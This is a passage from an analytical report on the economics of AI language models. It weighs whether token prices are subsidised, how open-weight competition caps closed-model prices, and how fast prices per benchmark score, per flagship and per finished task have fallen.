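Those who reject the subsidy view often concede the point about subscriptions, as Goedecke does, but dispute that metered prices are subsidized. A host that loses money on each token loses more as it grows, and it has no advertising business to cover the losses, so it can't continue for years. Some hosts do seem to make money. In *DeepSeek's cache-driven API advantage*, the research firm Sacra estimates gross margins of about 50% at Fireworks and 45% at Together, another American host.

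In China, however, some hosts have sold at a loss with investors' money. Cheng's *Surging users, widening losses, and leased compute* reports that SiliconFlow, the country's largest independent seller of tokens, spent 1.24 yuan for every yuan of revenue in 2025, and attributes the loss to a price war. The loss was proportionally larger on its public cloud service, where customers buy tokens. China AI Dispatch's *The Toll Booth* reports a gross margin of −119% on that service, which means SiliconFlow spent about 2.19 yuan per yuan of revenue. By June 2026 the company had completed seven funding rounds and used only about a third of the money, so it can keep selling at a loss for some time.

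Even these losses don't prove that SiliconFlow sells a token for less than it costs to produce on a busy machine. A host that leases its chips also pays for them when they are idle, and a young host can have many idle chips. The accounts of PPLabs, another Chinese host, fit that explanation. The gross margin of its AI cloud business improved from −95.1% in 2024 to −10.7% in 2025 as revenue grew more than tenfold, according to Lee's *PPLabs eyes capital refresh as losses linger on heavy investments* (FT中文网). Investors were still covering a loss in 2025.

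The subsidy claim is therefore sound for free users, for subscribers who use most of a large allowance, and for some Chinese hosts. It does not hold for metered access to the leading American models, where even Rolfes estimates margins of more than 70%. It is unresolved for cheap models such as Muse Spark and Luna, because their developers don't publish serving costs.

This is a problem for the subsidy view, because the steep price falls that started the argument were mostly in metered prices. Losses on a $200 plan can't explain why a million metered tokens cost less than they did a year ago. Those losses matter more for a company's total profit, though they matter less at Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from use-based charges, than they would at a company that relied mainly on subscriptions.

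## The view that serving pays now but competition will take the margin

A third group accepts that the leading developers earn wide margins on metered access but expects competition to take them away. It sees falling prices as bad news for sellers even if every request makes money today. The investment firm N47, in *The AI price collapse has only just begun* (2026), agrees that OpenAI and Anthropic sell tokens at high margins but doubts that those margins will last through 2027. It thinks both companies' token revenue will soon peak, after which they will have to earn more from applications built on their models.

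### Why near-equal products sell at cost

A commodity is a product that buyers choose on price alone, because one seller's version is as good as another's. Suppose two developers sell equally good models that cost $2 per million tokens to serve, and both charge $10. If one cuts its price to $9, it takes most of the other's customers. The other cuts to $8, and each further cut is worth making as long as the price stays above $2, the marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). At $2 the serving margin is zero, and neither developer recovers any of its training costs.

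The marginal cost of serving can be lower than the full cost. In Goedecke's estimate, serving a million tokens costs $1.04, of which $0.91 is for chips and $0.13 is for electricity and cooling. A company with idle chips it has already bought spends only $0.13 more to serve another million tokens, so it gains by selling them at $0.20. If the industry has too many chips, prices could fall too low to cover the cost of replacing them.

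A chip shortage weakens price competition, because a seller whose machines are full can't serve the customers that a lower price would win. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Wide margins in 2026 may therefore partly reflect scarce chips, and competition may not have its full effect until supply catches up.

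*AI Models Are the New Rebar*, an essay on Dubach's website, gives two precedents. Airlines, like AI companies, have high fixed costs and a low cost for each additional customer, and their combined net margin from 1945 to 2000 was 0.8%. In steel, small mills began with reinforcing bar, the cheapest product, and the big producers retreated to more profitable ones. The small mills then moved up to structural and sheet steel, and one of them, Nucor, became the largest American steelmaker. The essay compares open-weight models to the small mills because they take routine work first. Customers can also switch models more easily than they can switch airlines. Most sellers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so switching can take two lines of code.

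### How open weights cap a closed model's price

Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Scientific American reports that in Moonshot's own benchmark results, K3 generally beat Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $25 per million output tokens, but lost to Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, to GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $30. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model two points behind Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index in September, at 30% of the price. Applied to K3's output price, that ratio implies a price of $50 for Fable 5.

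A customer who needs only what Opus 4.8 can do has little reason to pay $25 per million output tokens when K3 gives a similar result for $15. Anthropic can still charge more for Fable 5 than Moonshot does for K3, but only by as much as the extra ability is worth to the customer. Suppose a job takes 10,000 output tokens on either model, which cost 15 cents on K3 and 50 cents on Fable 5, ignoring input tokens. Suppose also that K3 fails one job in five, Fable 5 fails one in ten, and a person has to repair each failure.

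| Cost of repairing a failure | Saving per job from using Fable 5 | Most the customer would pay for Fable 5, per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.10 | $25 |
| $3.50 | $0.35 | $50 |
| $20.00 | $2.00 | $215 |

The failure rates are invented, but the table shows why some customers readily pay $50 while others find it far too expensive. If a new open-weight model matched Fable 5's failure rate at K3's price, the saving would be zero in every row and no customer would have a reason to pay more than $15.

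Anthropic could respond by cutting the price of Fable 5 to $15, and might then keep every customer. The open-weight model would have won no business, but competition from it would have cut the price by 70%. The analyst Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price".

A cheap closed model can cap prices too, but its developer can withdraw it or charge more for it later. Once a developer has published a model's weights, any company with enough chips can undercut the developer's own price, so the cap falls as serving gets cheaper. Publishing the weights may still benefit the developer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Chinese developers are short of chips, partly because of American export controls, and that publishing the weights lets them use computing capacity that other companies have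 built. It is also hard to compete on price with a company that doesn't need its model to earn anything. Meta has given away an 816-billion-parameter model, Muse Spark Open, and according to Patience makes no money directly from it.

OpenAI's price cuts in August 2026 fit this view fairly well. N47 reports that OpenAI cut the price of its budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% and that of the larger Terra by 20%, while the flagship, Sol, gained a faster mode at twice the price. Luna got the largest cut and had the closest substitutes among cheap open-weight models, although its serving cost may also have fallen the most.

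The evidence from October is harder to interpret. K3.1 Pro went on sale at half the price of Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If the commodity argument is right, similar models should sell at the same price, as these two do. But GPT-6.1 Sol was already on sale, so here the closed model may have capped the price of the open one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

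The cap matters most when open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

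A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. K3 was 95 days behind when it was released, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind. Raschka notes that the developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January on its index of general ability, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be a better guide to performance in real work. If so, the three-month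 estimate understates the lag customers experience.

The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. The cap is therefore about three months looser for a government agency or bank that refuses to use Chinese models.

A developer can charge a premium for a model from its release until something much cheaper matches it, so the premium lasts roughly as long as that lag. The invented firm from the first section spent 90 to develop a model that clears 60 a year, so after four months it has recovered 20. To recover all 90 in four months, it would have to clear 270 a year, or 135 a year if the lag were eight months. GPT-5 had only about four months as OpenAI's flagship, which helps explain why, by Sevilla and colleagues' estimates, it did not earn back its development costs.

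The premium lasts for a while after an open-weight model catches up, because companies take time to test a new model and many have contracts with their current supplier. But a developer that expects the premium to last four months has to earn its money much faster than one that expects it to last twelve.

### Who buys open-weight models

Both sides cite demand figures. Those who expect models to become commodities often cite OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies through one account. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places there by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the open-weight share of all tokens at 31% in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026.

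Those who think customers will keep paying for the best models cite Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey of American businesses by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The polling company Morning Consult questioned about 400 decision-makers for the survey in September. 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that Anthropic took 55% of their spending on access to language models, up from 40% a year earlier, and OpenAI took 31%, up from 27%. Over the same year, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%.

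Vercel, a web-hosting company that also routes requests to many models, falls between the two, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

| Source | Period in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | November | 73–78% | Just over 25% |
| Vercel | August | 56% | 14% |
| Menlo Ventures | September | 19% | 4% |

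All three show open-weight models with a much larger share of the tokens than of the money. The difference follows from price. In the Menlo survey, open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, so the open-weight share of spending is:

(19 × $0.13) ÷ (19 × $0.13 + 81 × $0.70) = 4.2%

The token shares differ so much because each source counts different customers. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report from another investment firm, estimates that OpenRouter handles only 5% to 10% of the world's AI tokens. OpenRouter's users are mostly start-ups and developers who are experimenting, while large companies tend to buy through the big cloud providers. OpenRouter's data also leaves out models that customers have adapted to their own data, which make up 95% of the tokens at Fireworks. So its data omits many of the most loyal buyers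 of closed models, but also much of the business use of open-weight ones.

The Menlo survey leaves out consumers and every company outside the United States, including the Chinese firms that are the natural customers for Chinese models. It may also miss open-weight models inside products that businesses buy. For example, the coding tool Cursor builds on a Chinese open-weight model (观察者网, *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI*, 2026), and a manager who pays for Cursor may not count that as spending on an open-weight model. Menlo's stake in Anthropic also calls for some caution, although the survey's finding about spending agrees with the other two sources.

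The spending figures weaken the commodity argument. Open-weight models can limit what closed models charge without winning customers, so their 4% share is little evidence by itself. But if they already kept prices close to their own, closed models would not sell for more than five times as much. Either the best models are worth that much more to customers, or many customers have not yet started to watch their costs.

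Activant Capital found some support for the second explanation. On OpenRouter, a model's capability rank predicted how much customers used it, but its value for money did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the fifth most used model even though customers could get smarter models for less. Activant expects this preference for capability over value to fade, at least in part. Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding tools by April and then capped each engineer at $1,500 a month per tool. Microsoft cancelled most of its internal licences for Anthropic's coding tool because of the cost. OpenRouter reports that spending on its platform has not kept pace with token use since early October.

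### The reply from staying ahead

Some people accept almost all of the commodity argument for individual models but still expect the leading developers to keep their margins. They argue that by the time an open-weight model matches a closed one, the closed model's developer has released a better one and charges the premium for that instead. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, puts the median time between releases at Anthropic and OpenAI at eight weeks, about half the time that open-weight models need to catch up. The newsletter Interconnects AI adds that each new closed model can do more valuable work than the last, so developers always have something new to charge for. Tunguz (2026), in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, observes that open-weight models have caught up several times, most recently with K3, but have never been clearly ahead.

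The autumn of 2026 followed this pattern. Willison reported that on the day K3.1 Pro went on sale, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53) and below only Opus 5.5 (58). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within weeks, and the gap opened again.

Nicolas also cites prices on OpenRouter, where a million tokens in January 2026 cost an average of $1.21 from closed models and $0.28 from open-weight ones, a ratio of 4.3. By October the prices were $0.52 and $0.084, a ratio of 6.2. The rising ratio makes the premium look healthier than it is, because the premium fell from $0.93 to $0.44 per million tokens, and developers pay for research in dollars. Sales volume grew greatly over those months, so the total premium may well have risen. The averages also depend on which models customers bought and how much cached text they sent.

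*Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that the list prices of closed models were a median of 5.6 times those of open-weight models, with no clear trend in the ratio since 2023. The estimated yearly change ranges from a 23% narrowing to an 86% widening, so the analysis can't rule out a substantial change in either direction. Still, the ratio has not visibly fallen during three and a half years of competition from open-weight models, which is some evidence against the view that it will collapse soon.

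The reply applies only to developers that stay ahead. Google's share of spending in the Menlo survey fell from 21% to 9% in a year, and even Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, says no company's lead is permanent, according to 岳. An industry in which two companies keep their premium and the rest sell at cost would support both views.

The cost of training new models weakens part of the case that serving is profitable. Altman and Goedecke both argued that the business would be profitable without that cost. But if the premium lasts only until open-weight models catch up, a company that stopped training would have to sell at close to the hosts' prices after some months. In that case, training the next model is closer to a cost of keeping the margin than to an optional investment, and a serving margin that leaves it out overstates what the business earns.

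### What would separate the two views

Both sides expect a model's price to fall once cheaper models match it, so more price cuts of that kind won't show which side is right. They disagree about the newest models. Suppose open-weight models stay three or four months behind. If developers can keep their premium by staying ahead, Anthropic's and OpenAI's serving margins on new flagships should stay about as high through several more releases. If the commodity argument is right, each flagship should earn a smaller margin than the one before, as customers find that slightly older models are good enough for most of their work. Price lists don't show margins, so it will take several years of company accounts to find out.

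The open-weight share of spending is easier to track. If businesses come to treat models as interchangeable, that share should rise unless closed developers cut their prices close to those of open-weight models. So far, the share has fallen among the American businesses in the Menlo survey.

The most direct test would be a long delay at one of the leading companies. If Anthropic or OpenAI released nothing better for six months while an open-weight model caught up, under both views the delayed company would have to cut its prices. If it kept its customers at the old prices, they would be paying for something that plays little part in either view, such as trust, contracts or avoiding the trouble of switching. Older evidence suggests this is possible. In a mid-2025 Menlo survey, reported in The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, only 11%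 of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier.

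## How fast prices have fallen, and for which models

The three views disagree about what falling prices mean, partly because "the price of AI" can refer to three things. The constant-quality price is the lowest price for a fixed level of ability, whichever model provides it. The flagship price is what a developer charges for its best model at a given date. The cost of a finished task depends on both the price of each token and the number of tokens the model uses. Since 2023 the constant-quality price has fallen steeply, while flagship prices have gone up and down without falling very far. The cost of a task has fallen mostly for customers who kept asking for the same quality of work.

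### The price of a fixed level of ability

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the list prices of language models with their scores on six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and conversation. For each benchmark it chose the score of a well-known model, such as GPT-4. It then went through the other models in order of release and kept each one that reached that score at a lower price than any earlier model had. A line fitted through these record-low prices gives a yearly rate of decline.

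The table shows the record-low prices for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. GPT-4 scored 33%. Prices are per million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token.

| Release | Cheapest model that matched GPT-4 | Score | Blended price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
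| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months. Epoch's fitted line gives a rate of 40-fold a year, while the first and last prices alone give about 26-fold. The line is steeper because most of the fall came in the spring of 2024, after which the price almost stopped falling.

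Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch left out models released before 2024, the median rose to 200-fold.

The highest rate, 900-fold a year, is for models that matched GPT-4o's score on the same science exam. It is extrapolated from four models released within seven months, over which the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. One release, Microsoft's Phi 4, cut the price 18-fold. Epoch warned that the fastest trends were recent and might not last. The slowest trends were for older and weaker models. For example, matching a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test cost $3.25 in June 2023 and $0.12 eighteen months later, a fall of about 9-fold a year.

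Epoch's newer estimate is lower, with prices falling 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They priced each question instead of each token so they could include reasoning models, which the 2025 study had left out because they produce so much more text. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

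The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. The price initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. This fits the argument that a flagship's premium lasts only until cheaper models catch up.

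The fall in prices shows little sign of slowing overall. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 analysis by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, used Artificial Analysis' measurements of cost per task to estimate that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

### Why the cheapest qualifying model is usually small

A model qualifies in these studies if it reaches the threshold on one test. Exceeding the threshold or doing well on other tests makes no difference. This favours small models, which are cheap to run and may be just capable enough to pass.

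Sixteen months after GPT-4's release, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has only eight billion parameters, matched its 67% score on the coding test HumanEval at $0.10 per million tokens instead of $37.50. But on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama scored 71% and GPT-4 scored 86%. Another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, cost $0.07, and human judges preferred its answers to GPT-4's, but it scored only 75% on MMLU. The first cheap model in Epoch's data to match GPT-4 on MMLU was Gemini 2.0 Flash, in February 2025, at $0.18. A customer who wanted GPT-4's coding ability and general knowledge in one model therefore had to wait longer and pay more than the record lows suggest.

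Developers can make a small model score well through distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model's answers. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. Developers can also tune a model to benchmark questions. Both effects make the constant-quality price fall faster on tests than in ordinary work. The same article predicts that below some size a model can't handle long, varied tasks however well its developer trains it, so there may be a limit to how far developers can shrink models.

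The record lows are also weak evidence about the cost of running a very large model, because most of them came from models that developers sold as the small or fast alternative to their flagship.

### Why other studies find slower falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on a whole benchmark by the lowest available price for those tokens. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast cost fell among the rest at a constant score.

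| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best models for the money | 90% range | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

A number below one means the cost rose, so the software data are consistent with no fall in cost. They come from only 13 models and prices, or 21 without the filter.

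Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding slower price declines than Epoch's 2025 study. They counted all the tokens a model used, which raises the measured cost of reasoning models. Their data start in April 2024, after some of the steepest early declines. They also used almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Like Epoch, they found that prices fell faster for better models, at 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

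Economists who measure inflation use another method, the hedonic index. They estimate how much each feature of a product adds to its price, then work out how prices would have changed if the features had stayed the same. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies this method to list prices from February 2024 to October 2026, weighted by how many tokens customers used. It holds ability, speed and several other features constant, and finds that prices fell about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices to benchmark scores for January 2025 to July 2026 and found that prices fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%.

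These rates are lower mainly because a hedonic index covers the whole market, including people who pay for expensive models, while Epoch follows only the customer who always switches to the cheapest model that passes. Gundlach and colleagues also find smaller price falls when they include all models.

Both hedonic studies also tracked individual models and found that a model's price rarely falls after launch. Zhu estimates a decline of about 7% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates 14%, but when it weights models by use, prices rise by about 11% a year. The rise came from two popular models that launched at promotional prices. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026. OpenAI's 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in August was therefore unusual. Nearly all the decline in prices comes from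 new models that are either better than existing ones at the same price or as good at a lower price.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports the largest total fall, roughly 600-fold, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That averages only about 4-fold a year, but the comparison understates the change because Gemini 2.0 Flash is a much better model.

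Du also estimated half-lives, the time a price takes to halve, from 60 dated prices. The half-life is 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means prices fall about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. These rates are low because Du compares models in similar market positions, without holding ability constant. Du also sorted models partly by price, which flattens the trends because a model that becomes cheap enough moves to a lower tier. The trends fit the data loosely, with time explaining 19% of the variation in economy prices and 31% in mid-tier prices.

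| Source | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 study | Cheapest model to reach a score, per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold (median 50) |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a constant score | April 2024 to late 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List prices at constant ability, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.3-fold |
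| Zhu | Posted prices at constant ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Du | Input prices of economy models | December 2022 to March 2026 | 1.9-fold |

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold estimate is the best of these for judging how cheaply a fixed, well-defined job can be done, because it is recent and counts every token. The hedonic indexes better show how sellers' prices changed in general. The 50- and 900-fold falls that people cite as evidence about frontier developers' profits have the least to do with the models those developers earn most from.

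### Flagship prices

The next table lists the price of a million output tokens for the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic at standard rates.

| Developer | Model | Date | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | $60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $30 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | $15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $150 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | $10 |
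| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $30 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | $75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $25 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | $50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $40 |

OpenAI's flagship model cost a third less in November 2026 than in March 2023, but four times as much as GPT-5 had fifteen months earlier. Over the same period, OpenAI's budget model became far better and far cheaper than GPT-4. GPT-5.6 Luna scores about 75% on the science exam where GPT-4 scored 33%, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.50 per million output tokens.

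Du's estimate for flagships agrees with the table. The fitted half-life is 3.59 years, but time explains only 3% of the variation in the twelve prices, so there is no real trend. Du attributes this to a premium for reasoning models, which cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. Part of the result follows from Du's definition of a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. GPT-5 launched at $1.25 and Opus 4.5 at $5, so both would count as mid-tier although they were their developers' best models. Du's conclusion still holds, because the table doesn't sort models by price and also shows no steady fall.

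The price increases of 2026 took two forms. Some developers released more expensive models. GPT-5.6 Sol cost three times as much as GPT-5, and Mythos 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. Others raised the prices of existing models. DeepSeek did this with V4-Pro and V4 Flash in August, and Google announced an increase for Gemini 4 Argon from December.

The autumn brought the cuts described earlier, 20% on Anthropic's Opus and half on OpenAI's Sol and Luna.

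Tracking prices by model name can be misleading. Sol was OpenAI's flagship in July and cost $30. By late October, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $10, but OpenAI had introduced a more expensive line, Astra, which reached $40 in November. The price under the Sol name fell 67% in about three months, while the price of OpenAI's best model rose 33% in four.

Input prices have fallen more than output prices. GPT-4 charged $30 per million input tokens, and Astra charges $8, or $0.40 for cached input. The agent request priced earlier, with its 100,000 cached tokens, would cost $3.09 at GPT-4's rates and 8.8 cents at Astra's, ignoring any charge for storing text in the cache. The comparison is hypothetical because the original GPT-4 couldn't read that much text at once, but the flagship price has fallen about 35-fold for customers who run agents, compared with a third for those who only buy long answers.

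### The cost of a finished task

Suppose an older model answers a question in 2,000 output tokens at $20 per million, which costs 4 cents. A newer one charges $5 per million but reasons at length and writes 10,000 tokens, which costs 5 cents. The answer costs more even though the price per token has fallen 75%.

Token prices can also rise while the cost of achieving the same result falls. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* compares two OpenAI models that solved about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high effort setting. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting. That is about 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold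 a year, at the lower end of the 5- to 10-fold that the article gives as a rough general trend.

Fewer tokens probably also explain most of the fall in cost in Roodman and Bye's most striking example. They estimate that a model OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 cost 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, and that less than eighteen months later GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. They call the earlier model o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini on that date. Du lists o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens, while Luna cost $6 in July 2026 and $1.20 after the August cut. If the earlier model was o3-mini, cheaper tokens account for less than a fourfold fall, so Luna must have used a tiny fraction as many tokens.

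Customers usually move to newer models, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose between 2024 and 2025 because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, even though any given score became much cheaper to reach. The cost of running SWE-bench Verified was roughly constant on average but reached thousands of dollars for some models.

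Evidence is thinnest for the long practical jobs that bring in much of the revenue. Zhu found no clear decline in the quality-adjusted price per completed task, but the data could have missed a modest fall. The software results in *The Price of Progress* have the same problem. The FrontierCode runs described earlier do show that a model with a lower token price can cost more to use.

A price cut doesn't necessarily reduce what a customer pays. If the price per token halves and each job uses twice as many tokens, the bill stays the same, but the developer has to produce twice as many tokens.

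### Open-weight models on their own

If competition keeps hosts' prices near cost, as Goedecke's argument assumes, open-weight model prices should show how much of the decline comes from cheaper serving rather than thinner margins.

In an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues sorted open-weight models into bands by their score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, and tracked the cheapest price at any host within each band. They used hosts' mid-2025 prices for old and new models alike, so every model ran on 2025 chips, which largely removes better hardware from the trend. The price of a given score fell 7- to 28-fold a year, depending on the band, averaging about 12-fold. A regression that included all open-weight models, not just the cheapest, gave 3- to 4-fold. The falls were smaller and more even across the bands than when the analysis included closed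 models, because prices for the better closed models had fallen much faster. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices.

*The Price of Progress* repeats the comparison with costs per benchmark:

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold a year | 4.6-fold a year |
| AIME | 11.7-fold a year | 4.7-fold a year |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the much faster price falls of 100- or 1,000-fold a year probably owe a lot to competition between developers. This matters for forecasts because competition can lower prices only until they reach cost, whereas technical progress can keep lowering them.

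The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The gap is small on the science exam, and on AIME the plausible ranges for the two groups overlap. A closed developer may also cut its prices faster because it has better engineers or has made its models smaller. The assumption about hosts also has a weakness, which Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Many hosts set prices for fast answers, so even the cheapest one may charge more than the minimum cost of serving.

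### What a price fall says about cost

A price can fall because a smaller model can do the same work, because chips or software have improved, or because the seller accepts a lower profit margin. The available numbers give a rough idea of how much each contributes.

Better chips account for the smallest part of the price decline. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It barely grew until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science exam had already fallen from $15 to $0.13 between November 2023 and May 2024.

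Software is harder to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The extra factor of about 1.8 presumably comes from better software and from chip improvements that raw computing power doesn't capture, such as faster memory. Together with the 49% gain in chips, it would cut the cost of running the same model by a factor of about 2.6 each year.

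Roodman and Bye find that the price falls 13-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about five to be explained by smaller models, shorter answers and thinner margins. That factor is only approximate, because the rates come from different periods and kinds of work.

Smaller models probably account for the largest part of the fall in prices. In their LessWrong analysis, Gundlach and colleagues say the number of active parameters has the most influence on the price of serving a model, because the computing and memory traffic for each token grow with it. A mixture-of-experts design keeps that number low. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

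The share of the fall that comes from thinner margins is the least certain. Epoch's 2025 study considered thinner margins as a cause but found no clear evidence for it. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) attributes the fall to excess supply and argues that some sellers have had to charge less than the cost of producing an extra token. Du calculates that software and design account for all of the decline and better chips for almost none, but the calculation credits software and design with everything the other factors don't explain, which would include any change in margins.

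Du's argument about reasoning models has a similar gap. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1 when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This assumes that R1 was profitable, which Yang You disputed, and that the two models cost about the same to run.

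OpenAI's output price fell from $6 for GPT-5.6 Luna in July to $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna in November, a twelvefold drop in four months. If better chips and software cut the cost of running the same model 2.6-fold a year, they would have lowered it by less than 40% in that time. The rest of the drop must come from a smaller or more efficient new model, a smaller margin, or a July price well above cost. Outsiders can't tell which from price lists.

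The prices of models that stay on sale are more informative. They barely fall after launch, while the cost of serving them should drop as chips and software improve. Suppose a model sells for $25 per million output tokens and costs $10 to serve at launch, for a margin of 60%. If the cost falls 2.6-fold in a year and the price doesn't change, the margin rises to about 85%. That supports the claim that established models are profitable, provided enough customers keep using them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that customers often switch to newer models, and a model with few remaining customers can leave chips idle.

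New flagships can't be compared this way, because each is a different model from the one it replaces and may be much larger. OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with $10 for GPT-5. It might have been passing on higher costs or charging more for ability that nobody else could match.

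## What it costs to serve a model with a trillion parameters or more

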